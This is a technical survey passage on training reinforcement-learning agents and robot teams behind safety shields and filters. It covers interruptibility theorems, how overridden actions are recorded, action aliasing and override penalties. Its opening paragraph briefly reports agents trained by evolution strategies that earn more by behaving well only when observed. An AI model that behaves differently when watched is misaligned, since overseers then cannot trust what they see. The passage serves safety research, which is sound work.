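An agent that was honest in both tasks would have an expected reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well only when observed. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite earning the least, because getting caught reveals the flaw in the reward. But these two rules get caught because they ignore changes to their actions, which also leads them to drink the whisky.

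The designer can sometimes choose whether Q-learning ignores a shield or adapts to it by changing which action the agent records. If the agent records the action it chose before the shield modified it, the modification becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account. Langlois and Everitt note that this is possible only if the modification depends on the agent's choice in the current state and not on the rest of its policy. A single-agent shield usually meets this requirement, and the filtered process of Oh and colleagues uses this kind of record.

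### Do the theorems apply to shields?

The 2017 theorem covers only interruptions that do not depend on the proposed joint action. In the model of El Mhamdi and colleagues, each agent checks a stop button before it chooses an action, and each agent is interrupted independently of the others. A shield, however, acts after the agents have chosen, and a central shield's interventions depend on all of their choices.

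This breaks the proof that discarding works. If a central shield overrides only unsafe joint actions, the steps that remain are those on which the joint proposal was safe. On these steps, the teammates' proposals no longer follow their usual probabilities. For a safe combination, the first factor in the sum becomes

P(a⁻ⁱ | s, aⁱ, no override) = π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) / P(safe | s, aⁱ)

and for an unsafe one it is zero. The agent therefore learns what its action is worth when its teammates happen to leave room for it. In the doorway example, B would keep its attempts to go only when A waited, and would value going at 10 however often A went. This is the same error as in the LessWrong example, since the deleted data contain the bad outcomes of a risky choice.

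Separate shields reduce the problem but do not remove it. Each responds only to its own agent's proposal, but the remaining steps still leave out every forbidden action the teammates proposed. The theorem better fits a mechanism such as a controller that takes over whenever two drones are within a metre of each other, whatever they propose. Even that controller would have to occasionally fail to take over, because θ must stay below 1 during training.

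The second condition is less of a problem for the result on joint-action learners. Once the state and the executed joint action are known, the reward and next state do not depend on how that action was chosen, even if a shield chose it after seeing the agents' proposals. Langlois and Everitt's results also allow modifications that depend on the policy, and they give action constraints as an example.

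However, both results require the agents to try every action, and a shield that always works never lets them execute an unsafe one. If a Q-learner records only executed actions, its value for the unsafe action never changes from its initial value. If that value is 0 and every safe action in the same state has a negative value, the agent will prefer the unsafe action forever, and its updates will also overrate the actions that lead to that state. In the original theorems, Q-learning can learn how bad a collision is because interruptions sometimes fail and let one happen.

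Policy-gradient methods, such as MAPPO and its single-agent version PPO, adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train simulated robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. The paper proves that the policy's gradient is unbiased if it skips the controller's steps but still counts the rewards from those steps. The steps can be skipped because the controller's choices do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they add nothing to the derivative of the episode's log-probability. This gradient is for the reward earned with the controller in place, so the policy adapts to the interventions, unlike Q-learning in the earlier theorems.

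The proof requires that the takeover depend only on the state. With a shield, the chance of an override also depends on the policy's parameters, because the shield steps in when the policy proposes an unsafe action. Suppose a one-step task in which the policy proposes an unsafe action with probability p. A safe proposal earns −1 and an override earns −2, so the expected reward is −1 − p. Its derivative with respect to p is −1, so the policy should lower p. If the learner skips the overridden steps, the estimated derivative is +1 and the policy raises p, because overridden steps add no penalty to the estimate. If the learner first subtracts the average reward, as PPO roughly does with its critic, the estimate becomes −p. This has the correct sign, but it shrinks as overrides become rare.

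### The data that discarding removes

Overrides tend to happen just before a collision would, so discarding the overridden steps removes close encounters and leaves mostly experience of open space. Larger teams lose a larger share of their steps, because one override removes the step for every agent. If each agent had an independent 10 per cent chance of an override per step, a team of four would keep 66 per cent of its steps and a team of ten only 35 per cent.

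A policy can get through training with this gap if the shield stays on, because the shield handles the situations the policy has not learned. The gap matters when the shield is removed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) showed this with a simulated drone in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*. Without its overseer, the drone crashed in 42 per cent of tests when its policy update had skipped the overseer's steps, and in none when it had also learned to imitate them. Daneshmand and colleagues also add an imitation term to their method, because skipping the controller's steps does not teach the policy how to act outside the safe region. Their policy imitates only the recoveries that succeeded.

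The difference comes from each group's goal. Leike and colleagues describe the goal of safe interruptibility as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. This suits an off switch, which people need to be able to use again. It would also suit a policy that will later run without its shield, if the policy could learn the real consequences of unsafe actions. But the shield prevents those actions, so an override is often the only evidence in the data that a proposed action was unsafe, and a learner that ignores overrides loses that evidence.

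Learning only to avoid interventions is not enough either. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander with an emergency stop that triggered when the lander descended too fast near the ground. When its only objective was to avoid the stop, the lander stayed away from the ground altogether. A shielded team's task reward normally discourages this, but if avoiding overrides counts for too much, the team may still give up useful actions near the shield's limits.

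## Training on the proposed or the executed action

When a shield overrides an action, discarding that step can remove the only evidence that the proposed action was unsafe. A learner that keeps the step must assign the reward to either the action the policy proposed or the one the shield executed. The better choice depends on the learning algorithm and, in a team, on whether the learner can observe its teammates' actions.

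### Four ways to record an override

Suppose a drone 2 metres from a wall proposes to approach it at 2 metres per second, and its filter reduces the speed to 1. The drone then receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records of this step. All four contain the r and s′ that resulted from flying at 1 metre per second.

| Record | Stored speed | Stored reward |
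|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 2 | r |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 2 | r minus the penalty |
| Executed action | 1 | r |
| Both, as two entries | 2 and 1 | r minus the penalty for 2, r for 1 |

Masking with a list of discrete actions avoids the choice between training on the proposed or the executed action, because it causes no overrides. Practice has varied for the other interventions. Among the general-purpose replacement and projection methods that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed, six stored the proposed action with a penalty, five stored the proposed action alone, and two stored the executed action.

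Könighofer and colleagues argue that the reward should be tied to the executed action, because a shield that overwrites actions can disrupt the association between an action and its reward. This seems too strong for a single agent with a fixed shield, since each proposal then has consistent consequences and, as they note, learning still converges. The benefit of training on the executed action in this case is efficiency, because every override gives the learner another sample of flying at 1. The disruption is more serious in a team, where the shield can allow a proposal at one step and override it at the next.

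The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, first published in 2022, was an early test of these options. It used single agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilize a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms, with ten runs for each combination of algorithm, shield and record. Three of the algorithms were off-policy: SAC, a deep version of Q-learning, and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), whose policy has no randomness. The other two were versions of PPO, which is on-policy.

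On the quadrotor, storing the proposal with a penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest overrides with both random replacement and projection. Its average reward was also higher than that of the unshielded agents. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most clearly for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the recorded action itself.

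The algorithms also differ on the pendulum task. In test episodes with a projecting filter, PPO with discrete actions had an average reward of −0.52 after training on executed actions, and the filter overrode its action in 28 per cent of steps. After training on proposed actions, the figures were −0.15 and 3 per cent. TD3 reached −0.07 with no overrides, whichever action it was trained on. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend penalising unsafe proposals where possible, and training on the executed action only with off-policy methods. However, both tasks reward the agent for staying near a safe resting point, so a penalty for unsafe proposals rarely conflicts with the goal.

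### Why on-policy methods need the proposal

An on-policy method such as PPO estimates its gradient by averaging the following quantity over the recorded steps:

A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

Policy gradient methods estimate the gradient by averaging, over the actions in the data, the advantage A(s, a) times the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely. The advantage is how much better a is than the policy's average in state s. This estimate is correct only if actions appear in the data as often as the policy proposes them, and a shield changes how often each action is executed.

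Suppose the drone's policy draws its speed from a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The filter replaces practically every proposed speed with 1. A small change in the mean has no effect on the flight, so the true gradient is zero. If the learner records proposals, its gradient estimate also averages zero, because proposals above and below 2 have the same outcome and their contributions cancel out.

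If it records executed actions, every entry has a speed of 1. The derivative of log π with respect to the mean is then (1 − 2)/0.2² = −25 at every step, about five times its typical size for a real proposal. The policy jumps towards 1 when the flight goes better than the critic predicted and moves further into the unsafe range when it goes worse, so errors in the critic cause large updates in either direction.

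PPO also needs the probability of the recorded action. It divides the action's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the old one, and stops pushing this ratio further from 1 once it leaves a narrow band around 1. If a program stores the executed speed of 1 with the probability of the proposed speed of 2, the ratio starts at about 0.000004. The program must therefore store the proposal with its own probability, but the advantage can be that of the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues build on a 2020 proof by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that the gradient remains unbiased in this case, provided the log-probability is that of the proposal.

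Off-policy methods have more freedom to train on the executed action. A record that flying at 1 metre per second in state s led to r and s′ is true whether the policy or the shield chose the speed, so a critic can learn from it. The record also stays true if an engineer later changes the shield, whereas a record of what happened after the policy proposed 2 metres per second becomes outdated. But the critic's update also uses the value of an action in s′. If the policy proposes an unsafe action there, the learner must pass it through the shield first, or the critic will have to estimate the value of an action that never appears in its data.

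### The doorway under different records

In a team, recording executed actions can mislead even an off-policy learner. In the doorway example, the shield makes robot B wait if both robots propose to go. Robot A proposes to go with probability 0.9, passing earns 10, and waiting earns −1. If B proposes to go 100 times, it passes about 10 times and the shield blocks it the other 90.

An independent learner that records proposed actions attributes all 100 outcomes to *go* and estimates its value as (10 × 10 − 90)/100 = 0.1. If it records executed actions instead, it attributes the 90 blocked attempts to *wait* and estimates the value of *go* from the 10 successes alone, which gives 10.

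| B's learner | Record | Value of go | Value of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Proposed | 0.1 | −1 |
| Independent | Executed | 10 | −1 |
| Joint-action | Proposed | −1 if A proposes go, 10 if A proposes wait | −1 |
| Joint-action | Executed | No data if A goes, 10 if A waits | −1 |

The value of 10 does not change when A's behavior does, but B cannot obtain it just by choosing to go, because A must also wait. Suppose B could take a detour that always earns 5. If training used B's proposed actions, B would learn to take the detour. If training used the executed actions, B would keep trying the door, which it values at 10, and would earn an average of 0.1. Discarding the overridden steps would produce the same overestimate.

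The blocked attempts can also distort the value of waiting. If the robots share their total reward, B's proposal to wait is worth 7.9, because A sometimes waits too and nobody passes. But A goes through in every encounter where B is blocked. If B proposes go half the time and records executed actions, the blocked attempts count as waits and raise its estimate for waiting to about 8.4. The estimate then depends on how often B proposes go.

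Tying the reward to the executed action is therefore poor advice for an independent learner. It works better for a joint-action learner, because the executed joint action determines what happens next. But this learner's data has a gap, because it never observes both robots going.

MADDPG, whose critics take the actions of all agents as input, can run into this gap. To improve B's policy, it takes a recorded joint action, replaces B's part with what B's policy would now propose, and uses the critic to find which change would raise the value. If the record contains "A goes, B waits" and B's policy now proposes go, the critic has to estimate the value of "both go". A neural network will extrapolate from similar cases, and might add up the effects of the two actions. In the data, B earns −1 when both wait, 11 more if only B goes, and still −1 if only A goes. Adding these effects gives 10 for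 "both go", but B actually earns −1 with the shield and −30 without it.

The learner can avoid the guess by passing the new joint proposal through the shield before evaluating it with the critic. The shield turns "both go" into "A goes, B waits", which has the correct value of −1. To do this, the learner must run a model of the shield during updates, with all agents' proposals as input. A central critic that values only states, as is usual in MAPPO, does not need an action as input. With such a critic, the learner can use the recorded proposals and their probabilities for the policy update.

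### Protecting the environment or the policy

For continuous actions, the choice of record becomes a choice about where the filter belongs. Markgraf and colleagues compare two formulations for a single agent with a projecting filter φ:

- In safe environment reinforcement learning, the filter is part of the environment. The critic learns the value Q(s, a) of a proposal a, and the algorithm needs no changes.
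- In safe policy reinforcement learning, the filter is the last step of the policy. The critic learns the value Q(s, b) of the executed action b = φ(s, a), and the algorithm differentiates through the filter.

For a policy without randomness, a = π(s), the gradient averages the following product in the first formulation:

∇π(s) · ∂Q(s, a)/∂a

In the second, the derivative of the filter appears as an extra factor:

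∇π(s) · ∂φ(s, a)/∂a · ∂Q(s, b)/∂b

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the policy's parameters. The remaining factors describe how a change in the proposed action affects the predicted value, either directly or through the executed action.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both formulations have the same optimal values. Any behavior that one policy can produce through the filter is also available to the other. For one class of algorithms, the two are identical even during training. These algorithms use a random policy and a critic V(s) that values only states, and they calculate advantages from errors of the form

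r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This expression contains no action, so it is the same whether the critic was designed with the proposed or the executed action in mind. Both formulations also use the log-probability of the proposed action, so they make exactly the same updates from the same starting point. Markgraf and colleagues confirmed this with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an on-policy method whose average returns in four tasks matched to every reported digit under the two formulations.

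### How action aliasing removes the gradient

The two formulations differ when the critic takes an action as input, but action aliasing affects both. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the drone's best approach speed is 0.5 metres per second and flying at speed b has the value −(b − 0.5)². The filter still caps the speed at 1, and the policy proposes 2.

With the filter in the environment, every proposal above 1 has the value of flying at 1, which is −0.25. An accurate critic is flat there, so ∂Q/∂a = 0. With the filter in the policy, the critic's slope at the executed speed of 1 is −1, so flying slower would help. But a small change in the proposal does not change the executed speed, so ∂φ/∂a = 0, and the product of the two slopes is also zero. In both cases the policy keeps proposing 2 and the drone flies at 1, although proposing 0.5 would be better.

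With more dimensions, projection removes only part of the gradient. If the drone also chooses a sideways speed that the filter does not change, the policy can still improve that speed. Markgraf and colleagues show that, in general, the missing component is the one perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. At a corner, where two limits apply at once, the filter removes more directions. To illustrate this, they trained critics for one fixed state of a quadrotor and then took 50 gradient steps. The policy reached the best action, which was safe, without a filter but not with the filter in either position.

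Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more damage when the filter is part of the policy, because the filter's derivative is exactly zero in the blocked direction, whatever the critic learns. When the filter is outside the policy, errors in the learned critic, which is never perfectly flat, may leave enough slope to bring the policy back.

Aliasing may also help explain why, in the earlier benchmark, training on proposals worked much worse with projection than with random replacement. If the filter replaced each unsafe speed with a random one between −2 and 1, an unsafe proposal in the example would be worth −1.75 on average. The critic would still be flat above 1 but would have a large drop at the boundary, and a policy that tries different speeds can learn from that drop. Projection produces no drop, because an unsafe proposal is worth as much as the safe action at the boundary.

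### Remedies and their results

All three remedies that Markgraf and colleagues compare use the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, multiplied by a weight w:

- A reward penalty subtracts w(a − φ(s, a))² from the reward. They use it with the filter in the environment.
- A per-sample loss adds the same term directly to the policy's training objective. They use it with the filter in the policy.
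- A penalty critic, which they propose themselves, is a second critic that predicts the sum of future penalties for a proposal. The policy then maximizes the task value minus this prediction.

For the drone with w = 1, the per-sample loss has a slope of 2 at a proposed speed of 2, so gradient steps reduce the proposal. The slope shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches 1, so the loss can bring the policy to the boundary but no further. A penalty critic also takes later steps into account. Compared with flying slower, flying at 1 now leaves the drone closer to the wall, where the speed limit is lower and another override is more likely. The critic's predicted penalty can therefore keep falling as the proposed speed drops below 1, pulling the policy inside the safe set. A reward penalty has the same long-term effect because the ordinary critic learns it as part of the reward.

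They tested TD3 and A2C on four tasks: the pendulum, a planar quadrotor, a "seeker" that must get past obstacles, and an energy system with a battery and a heat pump. Each result covers seven training runs with ten test episodes each. The table gives TD3's average return, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return with the best of four weights from 0.1 to 2.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
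|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy system | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better in three of the four tasks, as the theory predicted. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. With remedies, the order mostly reversed. In every task, at least one of the improved versions with the filter in the policy did at least as well as the reward penalty, according to the paper's statistical tests. The small differences are weak evidence. On the quadrotor, for instance, the reward penalty and the penalty critic differ by 1.5, while individual returns have standard deviations of 10 or more. Picking the best of four weights also inflates the results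 of all three remedies.

Override counts support the explanation of how the remedies work. On the quadrotor, TD3 with the filter in the environment triggered about 194 overrides per test episode, and the reward penalty with a weight of 2 reduced this to 46. With the filter in the policy, the penalty critic reduced overrides from 200 to 135 at the same weight. The per-sample loss left them at 193 even though it improved the return considerably, as expected if it moves proposals towards the boundary but rarely across it. The per-sample loss did best in the seeker task, where an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal and the best safe actions tend to be at the boundary anyway.

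For A2C, the reward penalty improved the pendulum return from −177 to −25 but slightly worsened the seeker's, from −19.5 to −22.0. Differentiating through the filter made TD3's training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower. For a single agent, storing the proposed actions and leaving the algorithm unchanged is therefore a reasonable starting point, and the safe policy formulation is worth trying if there is enough compute for it.

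### Aliasing between teammates

Markgraf and colleagues studied single agents, and their result does not apply unchanged to a joint filter. Gadipudi and colleagues' formula for two approaching robots shows why. In the earlier example, both robots proposed 1 metre per second and the filter slowed each to 0.3. If both raise their proposals to 1.4, the filter removes the whole increase and they still fly at 0.3, which is ordinary aliasing for the pair.

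But if only one robot raises its proposal to 1.4, it flies at 0.5 and the other slows to 0.1, so the first robot's critic is not flat. If each robot is rewarded for its own progress, both critics slope toward more aggressive proposals, and both robots can end up proposing their top speed without either gaining anything. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but it suggests that aliasing can be worse in a team. A single agent has no reason to return to safe proposals, but a robot in a team may also gain by moving further away from them, and an intervention penalty would have to outweigh that gain.

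### Why critics overvalue unsafe proposals

A critic can overvalue an unsafe proposal whether it trains on proposed or executed actions, but for different reasons. If it trains on proposed actions, aliasing credits the unsafe proposal with the outcome of the safe action that the shield substituted, so the learned value is too high for acting without the shield.

If the critic learns from executed actions, it has no data on unsafe ones and must extrapolate. Suppose the drone's goal is near the wall, and the critic has learned that flying at 0.5 metres per second is worth 2.5 and flying at 1 is worth 5. A network that extends this linear trend predicts a value of 10 for flying at 2. Training pushes the policy towards actions with the highest predicted value, so it moves towards 2. As with Q-learning on executed actions, the error spreads to earlier states, and the shield prevents the collision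 that would correct it.

Gadipudi and colleagues say aliasing is why actor-critic methods such as SAC can overvalue unsafe proposals. A later section reports how often their robots collided without the filter.

### Implicit Q-learning

The same difficulty arises when agents train from a fixed dataset, since they cannot try out an action to check its value either. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced implicit Q-learning for this setting in 2022. Gadipudi and colleagues adapt it to teams of robots that train behind a joint filter. Their program stores both the proposed and the executed actions, but the critics learn only from the executed ones.

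The method alternates between three steps. For each agent, the first fits a state value V(o) to the critic's values for recorded actions, where o stands for the team's observations and u for the executed joint action. It minimizes

|τ − 1[z < 0]| z², with z = Q(o, u) − V(o)

The term 1[z < 0] is 1 if z is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. A larger τ gives more weight to actions worth more than V, which pulls V towards the best recorded action. For example, if half of the recorded actions are worth 10 and half are worth −1, V is 11τ − 1. This is 4.5 for τ = 0.5 and 6.7 for τ = 0.7, the setting that Gadipudi and colleagues use.

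The second step of implicit Q-learning updates the critic towards r + γV(o′), where o′ is the next observation. Computing this target doesn't require choosing a next action, whereas Q-learning searches for the best one and SAC samples one from its policy. Training therefore never evaluates the critic on an action that is missing from the data.

The third step trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, so it never imitates an unsafe proposal. Each action has a weight proportional to exp(β(Q − V)), with β = 3, so the policy copies mainly the actions that turned out well. Gadipudi and colleagues also weight steps on which the filter intervened up to six times as heavily.

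Implicit Q-learning also saves computation because its value updates don't need the filter. A method that draws next actions from the policy would have to pass each one through the joint filter to find out what the robots would actually do. With the batch sizes of Gadipudi and colleagues, that would mean 8,192 filter calls per training step, which would take about 3 seconds.

However, it does not solve every problem that teams face. In the doorway, suppose B always proposes "go" and A does so 90 per cent of the time. The executed data contain "A goes, B waits" in 90 per cent of encounters and "A waits, B goes" in the rest. B earns 0.1 on average, but with τ = 0.7 its V is about 1.3, because the formula treats A's decision to wait as if B could have made it. With a large enough β, B's policy then learns to choose mostly "go", the action from its successful encounters, and so does A's. Together,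 the two policies would propose that both agents go, the one combination the shield never allowed, even though every joint action in the data was safe.

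## Experiments on penalizing overridden actions

Because of action aliasing, a shielded agent may never learn to avoid proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the shield must in that case stay on after training. An intervention penalty discourages unsafe proposals by reducing the agent's reward when the shield overrides it. The form of the penalty affects what the agent can learn, and in a team the designer must also choose which agents to penalize.

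### Forms of penalty

A constant penalty deducts the same amount from the reward at every override. A proportional penalty grows with the size of the correction, usually measured by its absolute value or its square. A barrier penalty depends on how far the proposed action violates the safety condition, so it can be calculated whether or not a filter acts.

In the earlier example, a drone is 2 metres from a wall and a filter caps its approach speed at 1 metre per second. The table compares three penalties for this case, each with a weight of 1. The slope is the increase in penalty per unit of proposed speed.

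| Penalty | Cost of proposing 1.1 | Cost of proposing 2 | Slope at 1.1 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute correction | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared correction | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |

A constant penalty is the same for a proposed speed of 1.5 as for 2, so a policy that always proposes about 2 can't learn from it that 1.5 is closer to safe. The policy can improve only if it sometimes tries speeds below 1. The other two penalties increase as the proposed speed rises above the limit, so they can counter action aliasing, although the squared penalty has little effect close to the limit.

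A barrier penalty would match the absolute correction here, because the filter removes exactly the speed above the limit. The two differ when a shield replaces actions instead of projecting them. If the shield made the drone hover after every unsafe proposal, even a barely unsafe speed of 1.1 would be corrected by the full 1.1. Penalizing actual collisions would not help behind a working shield, because none occur.

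How well a barrier penalty works depends on how far ahead its condition looks. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) compares two conditions for simulated cars that broadcast their positions, speeds and routes to each other. The simpler one lets the gap to another car shrink by at most 20 per cent in each 0.1-second step. A car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres per step, so this condition requires it to brake only once the gap is below 7 metres. But the car needs 16 metres to stop, even at the maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared.

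Their own condition uses the smallest margin predicted if every car braked to a standstill along its route. An action may reduce this margin by at most 20 per cent. If the margin is currently 1 metre, an action that leaves 0.8 metres meets the condition, while one that leaves 0.5 metres breaks it by 0.3 metres.

Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each penalty and tested them without a filter. On the training map, the policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometre with the longer prediction, 0.71 with the simpler condition, and 0.86 with a common heuristic that penalizes short times to collision. About the same number of cars reached their exits in each case. On a new map, the rates were 0.59, 1.61 and 1.27 respectively, so even the best penalty did not make the policies safe there.

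Designers can also combine the forms. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains a robot behind a filter and adds a barrier-based reward. *HULK* (2026) uses a similar method for a humanoid robot, with one reward term that penalizes both violations of the safety condition and the size of the correction. The correction penalty is capped at 1 before weighting, and is 0.63 for a correction of 0.5 radians and 0.98 for 1 radian. The cap keeps a single extreme proposal from outweighing the task reward, but the penalty barely increases for corrections above 1 radian.

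### The doorway with a penalty

In the doorway example, the shield makes robot B wait if both robots propose to go, so B's go is worth 10 − 11p, where p is the probability that A proposes go. Suppose B also pays a constant penalty c whenever the shield overrides it. Its go is then worth

10 − 11p − cp = 10 − (11 + c)p

The table shows how the choice changes if A is penalized as well. Here q is the probability that B proposes go, and waiting is always worth −1.

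| Who pays c | Value of A's go | Value of B's go | A prefers waiting if | B prefers waiting if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 − 11p | never | never |
| B | 10 | 10 − (11 + c)p | never | p > 11/(11 + c) |
| Both | 10 − cq | 10 − (11 + c)p | q > 11/c | p > 11/(11 + c) |

With c = 5, B prefers waiting once p exceeds 0.69. With c = 29, the threshold is 0.275, the same as without a shield, because a blocked attempt then lowers B's reward as much as a collision would.

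The penalty also brings back some of the instability that the shield had removed. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the value of B's go falls by 7.7 without a penalty, by 11.2 with c = 5, and by 28 with c = 29, which is again the same as without a shield.

If only B is penalized, the shield's tie-break, which the programmer may have picked arbitrarily, decides which robot learns to yield. Going always earns A 10, so A learns to propose it every time, and p approaches 1. Any positive penalty then teaches B to wait, because a blocked attempt earns −1 − c. The robots settle on "A goes, B waits", which is safe even without the shield. If the shield stopped A instead, A would learn to wait. Because A never learns to wait under the current tie-break, it would collide with a new partner that had learned to go if the shield were removed.

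Penalizing both robots gives A a reason to yield, but only if the penalty is large. When B always proposes go, A's go is worth 10 − c, so A prefers waiting once c exceeds 11. Suppose c is 12 and both robots start by always proposing go. Going is then worth −2 to A and −13 to B. Both do better by waiting, but if they switch at the same time, nobody passes. This outcome is unstable because either robot could now earn 10 by going. But robots that have stopped exploring might never discover this, and robots that still explore might both switch back.

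A large penalty on both robots has the advantage of making "B goes, A waits" stable again, because A would earn only 10 − c by pushing ahead. The shield alone had ruled out this arrangement, which is better when B carries something urgent.

In a shielded conflict, A receives a reward of 10 and B receives −1, while a collision would give each of them −30. To match the harm of a collision exactly, the penalty would have to be 40 for A and 29 for B, although the shield never overrides A.

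A single learner that controls both robots avoids most of this. It earns 9 − c for "both go" if one penalty applies, and 9 for either proposal in which one robot goes and the other waits, so any positive penalty breaks the tie in favor of a safe proposal. In all these cases, the learner must attach the penalty to the proposed action. If it attached the penalty to the executed action, the penalty would count against waiting.

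### Dividing the cost among moving robots

The simplest rule is to penalize the agent whose action the shield changed, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did with a constant penalty. But that agent may not have caused the conflict. In the earlier example based on the filter of Gadipudi and colleagues, robot i approached at 1 metre per second, and robot j, which had proposed to stand still, had to back away. A penalty based on each robot's own correction would penalize both equally.

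Because this filter splits the correction evenly between two robots in conflict, penalizing each for its own correction has the same effect as penalizing both for the conflict. A penalty based on a fixed limit for each robot would give a different result. If the limit on approach speed were 0.3 metres per second, i would be penalized for exceeding it by 0.7 and j would receive no penalty.

Xu and colleagues use both rules. Their barrier penalty applies to both cars in a pair, while their intervention penalty applies to each car for changes to its own action. Each car runs its own filter, which uses the broadcast states and that car's proposal, so the other cars' simultaneous proposals don't affect its penalty, unlike in the doorway. Those cars' behavior still affects later penalties by changing the positions and speeds the filter uses.

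Other researchers try to measure who is responsible. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) calculates how likely a violation would have been if some of the agents had followed a safe policy. It repeats the calculation for different groups of agents and divides the blame using the Shapley value, which averages how much difference each agent makes when it joins a group. In an unshielded doorway collision, either robot could have prevented the crash by waiting, so the Shapley value assigns half the blame to each, whereas a penalty on overrides puts all of it on B.

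Equal blame can cause trouble in other tasks. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, describe three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep moving forwards. If all three pay equally for a near-collision, their corrections conflict and the load gets stuck. *SafeDiSTL* instead uses a differentiable model of the motion to estimate how strongly each robot's action affected the violation. For robot i, let zᵢ be this sensitivity, N the number of robots, and Δc the latest increase in the episode's worst violation. Robot i then pays

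N Δc zᵢ / (z₁ + … + z_N)

If Δc is 0.2 and the three sensitivities are 3, 1 and 0, the robots receive penalties of 0.45, 0.15 and 0, which average to 0.2. The sensitivity measures only the size of a robot's influence, so a robot whose action reduced the danger may still receive a large share of the penalty.

In the transport task, Zheng and colleagues' method succeeded safely at 1.6 to 5.1 times the rate of other methods with safety constraints. Those methods differ from theirs in more than how they divide the cost, so the result does not isolate the effect of the division.

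An ablation in *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) comes closer to isolating it. The method trains simulated cars to merge onto a motorway and requires larger policy corrections from cars whose actions create more avoidable risk. The comparison version assigns every car the same responsibility. The table gives averages over three sets of 100 test episodes.

| Traffic | Successful merges, by responsibility | Successful merges, equal | Speed, by responsibility | Speed, equal |
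|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88% | 59% | 24.9 m/s | 16.2 m/s |
| Medium | 51% | 50% | 22.8 m/s | 16.7 m/s |
| High | 31% | 13% | 22.0 m/s | 13.9 m/s |

Equal responsibility made traffic much slower at every density without making it safer. In heavy traffic, for example, crashes occurred in 6.7 per cent of episodes instead of 4.7. These experiments constrained policy updates rather than penalizing overrides, but they support the concern that holding every agent equally responsible makes a team too cautious.

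### A drone trained behind its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied penalties on a single drone, where the question of who pays does not arise. They compared three changes to training:

- The filter corrects actions during training as well as afterwards.
- The learner deducts α times the squared size of each correction from the reward.
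- Every episode starts in a state from which the filter can keep the drone safe.

The experiment used PPO to train a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds. The drone received a reward of up to 1 per step for staying close to the path, for a maximum total of 250. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path exactly would have taken the drone outside it. The filter planned 20 steps ahead to check that the drone could remain safe after each command.

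With α = 1, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried every combination of the three changes, and using all three gave the highest return. They then varied the weight. The table compares these policies with two trained without a filter, one of which received a penalty of 0.1 for each step that broke a limit.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
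|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for broken limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

For penalty weights α between 0.1 and 10, the return with the filter varies little relative to its standard deviations of about 14, but the return without the filter changes greatly. At α = 1, which gave the best filtered return, the policy was almost useless without the filter. At α = 10, it did equally well on average with and without the filter, although a standard deviation of 50 suggests that some unfiltered flights still went badly. Tuning the penalty only with the filter on could therefore produce a policy that depends heavily on the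 filter.

A high return also does not mean that a policy is safe. All of the policies broke the limits when they flew without the filter, though less often at higher penalty weights. The two policies trained without a filter had the highest returns when flying without one, but the task rewards staying on a path that runs outside the permitted area.

The penalty also made flights smoother. When a policy keeps pushing against a limit, the drone can jerk back and forth as the filter repeatedly stops it. The measure of how quickly the commands changed fell from 9.4 at α = 0.1 to 3.8 at α = 10.

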